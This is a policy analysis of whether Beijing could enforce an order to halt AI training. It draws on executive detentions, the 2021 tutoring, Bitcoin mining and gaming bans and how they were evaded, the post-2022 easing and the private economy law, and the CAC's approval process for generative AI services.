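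None of these totals separates business people from officials. Listed companies' disclosures provide a partial count of detained bosses. By mid-June 2024, investigators had detained the chairs or controlling shareholders of at least 17 companies listed on the mainland that year, roughly one listed company in 300, and had already released several of them, according to Caixin's *China Anti-Graft Investigators Detain Top Leaders of 17 Listed Firms This Year* (2024). The Economist, as summarised in Semafor's *China widens corporate anti-corruption crackdown* (2025), counted dozens of detained bosses in 2025 and thought the number at unlisted firms was probably higher. The risk to any one executive is still small, but most executives in China have probably heard of someone who was detained.

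### Bao Fan's missing two years

Bao Fan founded the investment bank China Renaissance and helped arrange the 2015 merger that made Didi dominant. In February 2023 the bank announced that it could not reach him, and later that he was cooperating with an investigation. Bao resigned a year after he disappeared, and the company cited health and family affairs, according to The Edge Singapore. The company did not mention that he was in custody, which is a reason to be careful with the explanations other founders have given.

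Several sources told Caixin in August 2025 that Bao "has come out", according to The Standard's *China releases once high flying boutique banker Bao Fan after two years*. Press reports linked his detention to a case against a former colleague, but the authorities never publicly explained it, according to Nation Thailand's *Prominent Chinese financier Bao Fan freed after over two years in detention* (2025). No charges against Bao are publicly known.

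Bao was gone for about thirty months, five times the limit on liuzhi when he disappeared and about twice the current limit. Either the authorities also used other kinds of custody or they did not keep to the limits. He had also lost $750 million by September 2024, according to Fortune's *One of China’s most famous bankers loses $750 million in wealth* (2024).

The case was a vague deterrent, because bankers learned that a very well-connected person could vanish but not what they should avoid doing. If the party-state ordered firms to stop training AI models, founders would at least know which conduct would get them into trouble.

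### Eighteen years in prison

Ren Zhiqiang, a Party member and retired chairman of a state-owned property group, wrote an essay in early 2020 on the government's handling of Covid. It described an unnamed leader as a naked clown who insisted on being emperor, and readers took this to be Xi. Ren disappeared in March. That September a Beijing court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for corruption, bribery, embezzlement and abuse of power between 2003 and 2017. The court said Ren had confessed and would not appeal.

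Sun Dawu built a large private farming business in Hebei province. He had publicly praised human rights lawyers and exposed an outbreak of swine fever on his farms when officials were slow to admit it. In November 2020, after a land dispute with a state-owned farm, police detained Sun, several relatives and other managers. In July 2021 a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison on charges that included illegal fundraising, occupying farmland and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble".

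The verdicts are public, but it is an inference that the two men went to prison for what they had said. The inference is strong in Ren's case, because the investigation began within weeks of his essay and concerned conduct up to seventeen years old. Sun's case is less clear, because the land dispute had given local officials a separate grievance against the company. Neither man ran a technology firm, and none of the founders of the largest internet groups went to prison in the crackdown.

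### Police who come for the money

Some detentions are local attempts to raise money and have nothing to do with Beijing's wishes. Police from a poor county travel to a rich city in another province, detain a company's owner and freeze its accounts. The owner may then get lenient treatment in return for handing over "illegal gains", some of which end up in the county's budget. Chinese commentators call this deep-sea fishing. It became a national scandal after land sales, a main source of local revenue, began to collapse in 2021. According to a report from Guangdong province that circulated in 2024, out-of-province enforcement had affected nearly 10,000 Guangzhou companies since 2023. It is unclear how the figure was reached, and some of those cases must have been legitimate.

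Internet companies are easy targets for distant police forces, because police can often claim a case if a single victim lives in their area. In November 2023, for example, police from a city in Sichuan arrested Chen Shaojie on suspicion of running a casino. Chen ran the game-streaming company DouYu from Wuhan, about a thousand kilometres away. Nobody has shown that the police were motivated by revenue.

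The central government has condemned profit-driven policing, and a 2025 law on the private economy was meant to curb it, but NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, judged the law's provisions on government accountability weak. So Beijing does not fully control the coercion that officials carry out in the state's name. Local budgets also affect whom officials leave alone, since a city whose police seize money from companies elsewhere has a strong reason to protect an AI developer that pays taxes at home.

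### What fear achieves

Fear of personal punishment can quickly change how individuals behave. Jack Ma stopped criticising regulators and later gave up control of Ant. Such fear has less effect on whole companies, as Ant's slow response to the regulators suggests. Still, a threat to detain a founder would deter a secret training run far better than a fine like Cheng Wei's, and officials could make the threat the day they learned of the run.

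Officials might not know about a dangerous AI capability, because frightened people are poor informants. An engineer who discovers that a model can help design a weapon might reasonably worry that reporting it would get the boss investigated. Direct evidence of such silence is hard to find, because nobody can count warnings that were never given. Kumar's *In Xi's China tycoons are vanishing* describes anxiety among staff and investors, but it doesn't show that they conceal things.

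The available figures on emigration are poor. Henley & Partners, a firm that helps rich people obtain residence abroad, estimated that China lost a net 13,800 millionaires in 2023. It forecast a loss of 15,200 for 2024 but only 7,800 for 2025, a year in which liuzhi cases reached a new high. Rich people also leave because of taxes, schools and a weak property market. Founders who start AI companies in Singapore have commercial reasons too, such as American investors and easier access to advanced chips, so we don't know how much of the movement is due to fear.

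Most of the talent has stayed so far. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. The travel limits could affect whether younger people stay. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, suggests that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. Any later order to stop AI development would not reach those who leave before they are important enough to restrict.

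## When Beijing orders a whole industry to stop, does it stop?

Detentions and travel limits work on one person at a time, but an AI restraint order would have to bind a whole industry. Beijing gave three orders of roughly that kind in 2021. It banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, banned Bitcoin mining, and cut children's online gaming to about three hours a week. The large, visible businesses mostly obeyed within months, but much of the activity continued, with tutors working in private homes, miners operating at scattered sites with cheap electricity, and children playing on adults' accounts.

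### School tutoring

In July 2021 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued their *Opinions on Further Easing the Burden of Homework and Off-campus Training*, which covered tutoring in school subjects for children of compulsory school age. Local governments had to stop approving new centres, and existing centres had to become non-profit. Centres could not list on a stock exchange or take foreign capital, even through a variable interest entity. They could still teach on weekdays during term, but not at weekends, on public holidays or in the school vacations.

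The same document gave local officials a reason to act by making a county's success in reducing tutoring count in the official evaluation of its schools. By February 2022 the number of tutoring centres with premises had fallen from 124,000 to 9,728, and the number of online providers from 263 to 34, according to ministry figures in Global Times' *Private educational institutions in China are slashed by about 90 percent*. Nantong, one of nine pilot cities, had three of its nearly 500 academic centres left by late December 2021, according to the head of its education bureau, quoted in China Daily's *New rules ease burden on school students*.

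More than nine in ten tutoring centres closed, but the share of schoolchildren with tutoring in school subjects fell by less than half. Wei Yi (2024), an education researcher at Peking University, used a national household survey and found that the share dropped from 24.3 per cent in the last interviews before the ban took effect to 17.4 per cent in 2022 and 13.7 per cent in 2023.

The ban caused only part of that fall. The share had already dropped from 38 per cent in 2017 to 24.3 per cent in 2019, around the time of a milder campaign against tutoring companies. Wei estimates that the ban itself lowered the share by 6 to 8 percentage points, depending on the method. When Wei divided families into five income groups, only the second-richest group cut back significantly. The richest fifth did not, probably because they could still find and pay tutors.

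The survey also suggests that tutoring became more expensive. Average spending, counting families that spent nothing, was 2,454 yuan per child before the ban and 1,625 yuan in 2023. Dividing by the share of children with tutoring gives about 10,100 yuan per tutored child before the ban and about 11,900 yuan in 2023. This fits a separate survey of 3,633 parents, cited by Wei, which found that some tutoring had moved underground and prices had risen.

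Nobody knows how much of the remaining tutoring is illegal, because some of it takes place in the surviving centres and some parents presumably don't tell interviewers about illegal classes. But officials noticed the evasion almost at once. In 2021 the education ministry complained that tutoring in some places had gone "underground" or put on a different "vest", according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *China bans private tutors from giving online classes*. Some agencies were advertising live-in tutors for up to 30,000 yuan a month.

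The authorities responded with heavier penalties. For serious violations, China Daily (2022) reports fines of one to five times the illegal gains and a lifetime ban from working in education. *Gains made in reducing school stress* (Zhao, 2024) reports that disguised classes were still on the ministry's list of problems in January 2024. Two years later, Xinmin Weekly (2026) gave the example of an overworked Shanghai girl in her last year of junior middle school, who had weekend classes in maths, physics, composition, English and chemistry. Her parents had suggested she drop them, but she was afraid her marks would fall.

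Beijing softened its approach in 2024 without repealing the ban. In February the ministry published 20 draft articles that would give the industry its first national rulebook, according to Caixin's *China Releases Draft Regulations for After-School Tutoring Industry* (2024). In August investors read a directive meant to support the economy as a further easing, and shares in New Oriental, one of the biggest tutoring companies, rose over 13 per cent in a day, the Qatar Tribune reported.

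### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that race to solve a puzzle, and the winner earns new bitcoins. The machines can be almost anywhere, so miners go where electricity is cheap, which for years was China. China's share of the network's computing power was already shrinking, according to The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded*, but was still about 46 per cent in April 2021. Beijing then banned mining, citing financial stability and energy use.

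The best-known estimates of what happened next are in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). More recent estimates are in the *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) from Hashrate Index, a mining-data service, and in its next edition (Philpot, 2026).

| Date | China's share of Bitcoin computing power | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | about 46% | Cambridge |
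| July and August 2021 | about zero | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

The jump from zero to a fifth of the world's mining in one month was partly an artefact of how Cambridge located miners. Most miners join a pool, which combines the power of many machines and divides the winnings. The pool can see each machine's internet address, which normally reveals the country, and Cambridge added up these locations from four pools. But a miner who connects through a virtual private network, or VPN, appears to be wherever the VPN's server is. Cambridge's map showed 3 per cent of the world's mining in Germany and 2 per cent in Ireland, although its researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

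The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have built or found so much hidden capacity within a month. They think many Chinese miners never stopped, but hid behind foreign addresses during the first shock and went back to Chinese ones as they grew more confident, since a slow foreign connection costs a miner money. If that is right, the zero for July and August was wrong, and the industry was less obedient in those months than it appeared.

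But the ban did shut down a lot of mining. The whole network's computing power fell to less than a third of its earlier level in late June 2021. A VPN could not have produced that drop, because it only changes where a machine appears to be. Computing power had recovered by December, largely because miners moved their machines abroad, and by January 2022 the United States had 38 per cent of the total. The mining operations that survived in China tended to be small and scattered, and many did not use the public grid, where a large new customer would stand out.

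Hashrate Index also uses pool data but combines it with figures on machine sales and on the software that runs the machines, according to *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). That should make its estimates harder to distort with a VPN, but it also makes the two halves of the table not strictly comparable. Another data company, CryptoQuant, put China's share at 15 to 20 per cent in late 2025. Philpot's latest figure is about 8 per cent lower in absolute terms than a year earlier, a decline he attributes to continuing enforcement in Xinjiang, a western region with plenty of electricity. The price of bitcoin had also halved since October 2025, so some of these miners would probably have switched off even without enforcement.

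### What local governments gain

A Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) helps explain why mining survived. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that much of the region's energy cannot be sent elsewhere, so people use it to mine. A source at a mining-machine maker said some local governments, though short of cash, had built too many data centres, and the resulting glut of electricity and computing power had fuelled the rebound.

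This evidence is thin, since it comes from one anonymous person in the business, and it does not show that any official knowingly let a miner in. But a county with an idle data centre and power it can't export has a clear financial incentive not to ask its tenants too many questions. Nantong's officials had no such incentive to protect tutoring centres, and their superiors were counting the closures. The centres must have paid some local taxes and employed local people, but that seems to have mattered less to officials than the evaluation.

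Beijing also still lets companies in China develop, make and sell mining machines. Canaan, one of the largest manufacturers, made 2.8 per cent of its sales in China in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024. A source told Reuters that the share passed half in the second quarter of 2025. A government determined to end mining could have required sellers to report who bought the machines.

### Children's games

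From November 2019, game companies had to limit players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and block them between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 regulators cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. The companies have to check players' identities and log children out, so the state depends on the industry to enforce the limits on its own customers.

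Tencent, the industry's biggest company, says it complied. It reported that minors' share of the time spent on its Chinese games fell from 6.4 per cent in September 2020 to 0.7 per cent in September 2021, the first month of the stricter rule. These figures are based on the registered account holder's age, so a child who plays on a grandmother's account is counted as an adult.

The main independent test is *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023). It used records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and track how long people play. The records cover 7 billion hours of play in China over 22 weeks, 11 before the 2019 rule and 11 after. Play counted as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on six days of the week.

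In an average week, 0.77 per cent of player profiles showed heavy play before the rule and 0.88 per cent after it. Heavy play increased more over the same weeks in countries without such a rule, including Belgium and Russia, so there is no reason to think that the rule backfired. At the reviewers' suggestion, the researchers also found that heavy play rose from 0.44 to 0.59 per cent after the 2021 rule.

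This is weaker evidence than the size of the dataset suggests, because the records do not include anyone's age. If minors accounted for 6.4 per cent of playing time, as they did at Tencent, and all of them stopped, the total would stay the same if adults played about 7 per cent more. The average time per account rose by about 7 per cent after the 2019 rule, so if minors had stopped completely, adults would have had to play some 15 per cent more. That seems unlikely over a few weeks, but a partial fall among minors could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers had also decided in advance that a change would matter only if it doubled the odds of heavy play. If the same standard applies to a fall, even a complete stop by minors would count only if they had made up about half of all heavy players.

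Zendle and colleagues acknowledge the missing ages but still think the most plausible explanation is that the rule didn't work. Their results may reflect what small developers did more than what children did. Unity's customers are mostly small companies, and the records cover more than a million games, plausibly from tens of thousands of developers. Many of these developers may never have set up a serious identity check, and some children may have moved to their games when Tencent logged them out. If so, Tencent's figures and the study could both be right.

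### Why some of it stopped

| | School tutoring | Bitcoin mining | Children's gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| How visible it was | Centres advertise; a tutor in a flat does not | Large sites use conspicuous amounts of power; small off-grid ones do not | Companies see the account but not always the player |
| How many actors | 124,000 centres, plus individual tutors | Unknown; from companies to single miners | A few giants and perhaps tens of thousands of small developers |
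| What local governments stood to gain | A better evaluation if tutoring fell | Buyers for surplus power and idle data centres | Little either way, since companies do the policing |
| Substitutes | After-school sessions at school; private tutors | Mining abroad | An adult's account; games with lax checks |

In all three cases the state was most effective against organisations with something to lose, such as a licence, a building or a stock-market listing. It was much less effective against individuals, partly because there were so many of them, but demand also mattered. The tutoring ban did not reduce competition for places at good schools, and the official substitute, after-school sessions, did not satisfy the families who had lost their tutors. Attendance at these sessions rose, but Wei found a significant increase only among the richest fifth, who had not significantly cut their tutoring.

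Beijing could also tolerate the tutoring and mining that continued. If a seventh of the country's children still have tutors, most of the others have more free time, and a few hidden Bitcoin mines do not threaten the financial system. Beijing could tolerate far fewer exceptions to an order to stop dangerous AI training.

### Could a company hide a large training run?

AI training would probably be easier to stop than any of these. Only a dozen or so Chinese companies could attempt a frontier model, and officials know where to find them. Each mining machine works on its own, so a miner can split one big site into twenty small ones and lose very little. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so developers normally keep thousands of them close together for weeks or months, in a building that may use as much electricity as a town. Engineers can spread a run over distant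 sites, but this is harder and usually slower. A frontier run is therefore more like the big mines that closed than the small ones that survived.

The opposing argument is that an inspector would find it harder to recognise a forbidden AI training run than a mining operation. A mining machine can do almost nothing except mine, so a room full of them is proof of an offence. AI chips have many lawful uses, so a developer could describe a forbidden run as customer service, scientific computing or a minor update to an existing model, just as a tutor could pose as live-in household help. Electricity use would give a clue, because a training run tends to use power steadily while customers' demand rises and falls over the day, but plenty of lawful computing is steady too. To be certain, the inspector would need the operator's records or an engineer willing to talk.

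A city that had paid for an AI data centre would have much the same reason not to enforce a ban as a county with surplus power to sell to a Bitcoin miner. Companies could also move the work abroad, as many miners did. Kazakhstan had 18 per cent of the world's Bitcoin mining by August 2021. An AI developer that rented chips abroad would not need to ship its machines.

The effect of this evasion would depend on which training runs survived. If an AI ban left only small, scattered runs, as the mining ban mostly did, it would still stop the runs that produce frontier models. That would protect people only as long as dangerous capabilities required a very large run, and training methods keep getting more efficient. A single large developer that kept training under a friendly city government would be a more immediate problem.

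Beijing could probably stop openly declared training runs at its best-known companies within weeks. It would have much more trouble proving that a busy data centre was not training a model under another name. Officials would have a better chance if they began requiring operators to keep detailed computing records before any ban. Many Bitcoin miners seem to have hidden in the first weeks of the mining ban, and an inspector who arrived after that would have no pre-ban records to check against the operator's account.

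## Why did Beijing ease off after 2022, and what did that change?

The crackdown hurt private business while the whole economy was slowing, and by early 2023 officials were trying to win back the companies they had punished. The officials kept most of their new rules and powers, however. Some researchers think technology companies now work out what the Party wants and supply it before anyone asks. If so, Beijing might be able to slow AI development with little more than a hint. But in most known examples, companies did more of something that was likely to be profitable anyway.

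### From the first signals to the 2025 law

In December 2022 the leadership's annual conference on the economy put growth first and promised firm support for private companies, as China-US Focus recounts. On 7 January 2023 Guo Shuqing, the central bank's Party secretary, said that the campaign to correct the financial businesses of 14 internet platforms was basically complete, according to Caixin's *China Wraps Up Two-Year Tech Crackdown, Top Official Says* (2023). Guo had spoken only about finance, though headlines around the world announced the end of the crackdown. A contributor to a DigiChina forum (2023) pointed out that the CAC and SAMR, which regulate data and competition, had made no similar announcement.

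In July 2023 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on strengthening the private economy, promising private firms equal access to resources and equal protection under the law. In October the Supreme People's Court issued 27 articles of guidance, in which it told judges to keep business disputes separate from crimes and to correct wrongful convictions. But Tai and Luo (2024) cite a business school's survey that still found widespread pessimism among private firms, whose leaders had not forgotten the arrests and campaigns.

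Then the games regulator frightened investors again. On 22 December 2023 it published draft rules that would have limited players' spending and banned rewards for daily logins. Tencent's shares fell by about 12 per cent that day, and those of NetEase, its main rival, by about a quarter. At the lowest point, the two companies' combined market value was down by about $80 billion. The regulator approved 105 new games three days later, and the Party official responsible for the industry reportedly lost the job within about a week. In late January the draft disappeared from the regulator's website without any announcement.

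Beijing dropped the draft gaming rules within a month because of investors' reaction, without any company having to disobey them. The tutoring ban had also wiped out billions of dollars, yet Beijing never repealed it. The ban was issued in the name of the Party's central leadership, while the gaming draft came from a single agency at a time when the leadership was trying to reassure business. An AI restraint order might collapse just as quickly if it came from one regulator, but would probably survive a fall in share prices if it came from the Politburo.

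On 17 February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, the first such gathering in about six years, according to The Japan Times (2025). Jack Ma attended, as did Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, whose models had startled American investors a few weeks earlier. China Observers' *Xi Jinping’s Grand Bargain* reports that Xi promised private firms the same protection as state ones. He also told them to "unify thinking and action" with the Party's view of the economy, in Nye and Sun's translation. In *What Does Xi’s Meeting With Entrepreneurs Mean for the Private Sector?*, the economist Michael Pettis (2025) argued that such events produce little except "a surge in hopeful articles" unless the government spends more to raise demand.

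### Why the leadership changed its mind

China's economy grew by only 3 per cent in 2022, when the target was about 5.5 per cent. Covid lockdowns and a property slump caused most of the shortfall. The leadership could not quickly repair the property market, but it could ease its pressure on internet companies, which also employed many young graduates. Unemployment among urban 16- to 24-year-olds reached 19.9 per cent in July 2022 and 21.3 per cent in June 2023, after which the statistics bureau stopped publishing the figure for several months. New hiring at the top ride-hailing, shopping, gaming and social media companies had already fallen by half in the year to December 2021, according to a Rhodium Group analyst in the DigiChina forum. KTVZ's *China's crackdown on tech giants is 'basically' over, top official says* reports that Guo said in the same January interview that officials would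 encourage the platforms to create more jobs.

Lost investment is a weaker explanation for the start of the retreat. A Leiden University contributor to the DigiChina forum noted that venture capital investment in Chinese technology as a whole reached a record in 2021, the most intense year of the campaign. This is compatible with Rong and colleagues' finding that investment fell in the big platforms' own industries, since investors could move to chips or robots. Foreign direct investment turned negative for the first time in a quarter of a century, but only after the first steps of the retreat, so it can help explain only the later ones.

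Rivalry with the United States also gave Beijing a reason to ease off. In October 2022 Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and a CSIS adviser in the forum argued that Beijing now needed every capable company to help replace American technology. But the government had first signalled an easing early that year, before the restrictions. The rivalry mattered much more by February 2025, which probably explains why Xi wanted AI and chip entrepreneurs at that month's meeting.

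Regulators had also finished much of what they set out to do. Ant was under financial supervision, new data laws were in force and mergers faced stricter review, so regulators could ease off without giving up their original aims. Weak growth and the shortage of jobs seem to have started the retreat, and competition with the United States has made a return to the old campaign less attractive. An order to stop training AI models would face both pressures from the start.

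### Can a company enforce the private economy law?

The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since 20 May 2025, has 78 articles. At the official press conference on it, the vice-minister of justice, Wang Zhenjiang, admitted that private firms had suffered partly because officials had not carried out existing policies. These are the provisions in the law's official text that matter most to a company in dispute with the state:

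| Article | What officials must do | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Give firms time to adjust before new rules apply; not apply them retroactively | No specific remedy |
| 62 | Seize or freeze no more property than the case allows | Correction, compensation for losses, discipline for the officials |
| 64 | Not police firms in other regions for profit | Correction, discipline for the officials |
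| 70 | Keep local governments' promises and contracts, or compensate firms if the public interest requires a change | Correction, compensation for losses, discipline for the officials |

In most of these cases, other officials order the correction. Article 65 confirms that firms may also complain, apply for an official review or sue. But Chinese administrative law lets a company challenge only decisions about itself, not rules that bind everyone, and provides no way to sue the Party.

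The legal scholar Jamie Horsley thinks the law adds little to existing law. A February 2025 draft would have made governments report regularly to the legislature on how they treated private firms, but legislators dropped that duty without explanation (Horsley 2025, *China’s New Private Economy Promotion Law*). Horsley also cites a Chinese expert who expects few lawsuits, because companies want to stay on good terms with their regulators. After the law passed, an official from the state planning agency conceded that "gaps" remained in support for private firms, according to the South China Morning Post.

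A company that lost its business to a change in national policy, as the tutoring companies did, would get no compensation under the law. Horsley notes that China has promised foreign investors compensation for such losses in more than 150 treaties. A foreign fund might therefore have a better claim to compensation than a Chinese founder if Beijing halted an AI developer's work.

Article 45 could cause more trouble for a restraint order. It requires officials to allow whatever adjustment period is "necessary", though in an emergency they could presumably decide that none was. If they announced a ban three months ahead, developers could use that time to finish their largest training runs.

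Equal treatment with state firms also means greater criminal liability for private managers. China has extended to them three criminal offences that once applied only to staff of state companies. Since 1 May 2026 they have also faced the same penalties for corruption as those staff, as Caixin's *Why China's Private Firms Need Civil Remedies, Not Criminal Charges* (2026) explains. Article 5 of the private economy law requires companies and their managers to support the Party's leadership, and Article 34 gives party organisations a role in "political guidance", though no vote. The law makes local officials somewhat easier to restrain but does very little to restrain the central leadership.

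### Clearer rules or better guesses?

In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Lizzi Lee and Jing Qian describe what replaced the campaign as a bargain in which companies get steadier rules and some legal protection in return for accepting permanent oversight and working towards the Party's goals. *China's Private Sector Pivot* (Lee and Qian, 2026) gives the example of guidelines from February 2026 that define which data from cars may leave the country, so that carmakers no longer have to satisfy conflicting demands from several agencies. Party organisations and special management shares provide much of the oversight. Lee and Qian call the arrangement a hybrid model and warn that having to defer to politics may make companies less willing to take risks.

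That account fits overseas listings, where companies now know whom to ask, but it fits other official actions in 2026 less well. Officials blocked the Manus sale in a one-line announcement, gave lawyers confidential guidance about offshore companies, and restricted AI specialists' travel months before the State Council published a regulation on exit bans. The rules are clearer than in 2021, but officials still act outside them when they consider a matter important.

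Nye and Sun think that the hybrid model leaves out the companies' own part in the change. They argue that Chinese firms have often quietly resisted orders from above, so new rules alone cannot explain why technology companies have moved so far towards state priorities. In their view, companies show their loyalty early because they want the computing power, government contracts and regulatory approvals that the state controls. They describe the younger AI developers as "policy-native", meaning the founders designed them around state priorities from the start.

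DeepSeek is their main example. It grew out of High-Flyer, an investment fund that trades by computer, and was funded by the fund's profits instead of foreign venture capital. High-Flyer spent 200 million yuan on computing in 2019 and 1 billion in 2021, and had about 10,000 advanced chips before the American restrictions. In April 2023, High-Flyer announced that it would focus on artificial general intelligence, ten months before stock exchanges punished another big computer-trading fund. DeepSeek later released its models for anyone to use and adapt, and in March 2026 the government announced support for open-source AI.

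All of this also made commercial sense. A trading fund can use fast chips itself, and by April 2023 companies everywhere were investing in AI because of ChatGPT. Releasing free models brought DeepSeek, then little known, users, recruits and fame. It also took outside money in June 2026. Nye and Sun may be right that Liang saw political trouble coming for computer trading, but High-Flyer kept trading even though the state disliked it, and used the profits to pay for AI, which the state favored.

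Zhipu had less choice, because in January 2025 the United States put it on the Entity List, which cuts firms off from American technology. Nye and Sun write that Zhipu then trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei chips, and its much larger GLM-5 on 100,000 Huawei chips. The claim about GLM-5 is doubtful. Reuters reported that Zhipu's announcement mentioned Chinese chips for inference, which means running a model after training. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes adapting the model to seven Chinese chip platforms. It also describes trying out software written for Nvidia's chips during one stage of training, which suggests that at least some of the training ran on Nvidia hardware.

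Alibaba announced its 380 billion yuan spending plan a week after Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs. The timing may well have been meant to please Beijing, but a company can hardly plan spending on that scale in a week. Alibaba's cloud revenue was growing by 34 per cent by late 2025, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which had no need to please Beijing, were spending even more. Lee and Qian note that Alibaba also moved away from consumer finance, but regulators had forced that change on Ant.

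Other companies in the same generation aligned only when forced to. Manus moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. StepFun and Moonshot had offshore structures until regulators turned against them. Nye and Sun conclude that for today's companies alignment comes first and profit follows. To show that, they would need an example of a company that gave up something profitable without being ordered to, and none of their examples clearly did.

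### How much computing the state pays for

Compute vouchers are the most concrete form of dependence that Nye and Sun describe. Cities give companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting AI chips, usually in a local data centre. In March 2025 Shenzhen gave more than 40 AI and robotics firms nearly 200 million yuan in vouchers, with up to 10 million yuan for a single firm.

Nye and Sun's figures for Shanghai are ten times too high. They report 6 billion yuan in compute vouchers, 3 billion in vouchers for using AI models and 1 billion for buying data. The city set aside 600 million, 300 million and 100 million in its July 2025 notice. It pays up to 30 per cent of the cost of renting computing power. City and district governments together can cover the full cost for some small, young firms for up to a year.

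These programmes mainly serve small and medium-sized companies, according to Tom's Hardware. A start-up with twenty employees might depend on them, but a frontier developer would not. Shanghai's entire budget for compute vouchers would have covered about 0.5 per cent of the roughly 120 billion yuan that Alibaba spent on AI and cloud infrastructure in the year to September 2025. Threatening to withdraw vouchers would not stop Alibaba from training a model. Government contracts probably give officials more influence over the large groups. Nye and Sun believe that much of the demand for Alibaba's cloud services comes from public bodies and companies with state links.

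### Would companies anticipate a wish for restraint?

Companies can easily tell that Beijing wants more AI. The government publishes plans and funds them, and executives repeat the priorities in public. At the annual legislative meetings in March 2026, Lei Jun of Xiaomi and Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 submitted proposals that closely matched the state's list of technologies. Such declarations of loyalty, called *biaotai* in Chinese, require almost no sacrifice from the speaker.

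Holding back would be much riskier. A developer that misreads the government's wishes and builds a data centre still owns the data centre, but one that cancels its next model over a misread hint may lose its engineers and customers to a rival. A developer also has to guess what its rivals will do, because pausing alone would lose it ground and leave the danger largely unchanged. Each developer would therefore have good reason to wait for an explicit order that applied to everyone.

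Companies are more likely to respond to a hint with a public declaration. They might announce safety committees and praise the Party's concern while continuing their training runs. The CAC has already accused Didi of similar behavior, obeying in public while disobeying in private.

Companies' habit of anticipating what officials want would be more useful after a clear order from the top. Those that depend on official goodwill would compete to be seen complying. Officials could strengthen that incentive by reserving government contracts for developers that accepted limits on training and opened their computing records to inspectors. Developers could then earn through restraint some of the money they now earn only by expanding.

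## How does an AI service get permission to launch in China?

A company needs approval from the internet regulator, the CAC, to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public. Officials can therefore stop a launch much more easily than they could have stopped Didi's share sale. But a company can train a model without this approval.

A hypothetical start-up in Hangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to launch Lantern, a chatbot that anyone in China can use.

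### Which rules apply to Lantern

The CAC built the system in stages. In March 2022, its rules on recommendation algorithms began requiring some providers to file details of their algorithms. These algorithms select or rank what people see in a video feed or a shopping app. In January 2023, its rules on "deep synthesis" extended the filing requirement to software that generates text, images, voices or video. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, added a safety assessment for services like Lantern.

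These duties apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning services that could shape what people think or bring them together to act. A 2018 CAC rule gives forums, chat groups and livestreams as examples, but no rule defines exactly which services qualify. Lantern would certainly be covered, because Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, find that in practice the duties apply to every AI service open to the public, including image generators and interfaces for outside programmers, even if a foreign company developed the model.

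The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The start-up could train Lantern's model, test it for a year and let its own staff use it without asking the CAC for permission. A bank could do the same with an assistant for its employees.

### One word for two procedures

Lantern needs both an algorithm filing and a generative AI registration. Chinese officials call both *beian* ("putting on record"), and English accounts often confuse the two.

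| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI registration |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Recommendation rules of 2022, extended in 2023 | Interim Measures of 2023 |
| Who must do it | Public services that recommend, rank, search, filter, schedule or generate; firms that supply generative AI to other businesses | Generative AI services open to the public |
| What the company submits | Details of the company, the algorithm and the product; a self-assessment of security | Also a safety assessment, the user agreement, rules for labelling training data, blocked keywords and test questions |
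| How officials check it | Online | Online and in person, with tests by the local CAC office |
| Time | Up to 30 working days for complete papers | No fixed limit |

The self-assessment form for algorithm filing depends on the type of algorithm. Pi and colleagues report that the forms for recommendation and ranking focus on bias and manipulation, while those for generative AI focus on national security, misinformation and harmful output. The start-up must also name an employee responsible for the algorithm and submit a copy of that person's identity document and proof of employment. The company must report any change to the filed information within ten working days.

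Pi and colleagues describe both procedures as conditions of market access, which is slightly too strong for algorithm filing. The 2022 rules let a provider file up to ten working days after its service starts. In practice the difference is small, because some app stores won't list a new app without a filing number.

### Who does the testing

The start-up tests Lantern or hires someone to do it, then takes the results to the CAC's provincial office in Zhejiang. That office runs its own tests and may ask for changes before the national office gives Lantern a number. Pi and colleagues note that these rounds of consultation and testing have no explicit basis in law. The researchers could not observe how officials verify what companies submit, or whether the officials have the skills to do it.

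In a 2024 Financial Times report, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said its model had failed at the first attempt for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers what to change and passed the second time, but the process took months. Beijing's city government has since given applicants one-to-one guidance and says it has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

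The Interim Measures do not set out a formal refusal or a way to appeal. A company that fails makes changes and tries again, and it cannot launch the service until it passes. If it launches anyway, officials can order it to correct the violation or suspend the service, and can fine it under other laws, including the recently amended Cybersecurity Law. For most companies the delay is probably the worse penalty, because rivals are signing up users in the meantime.

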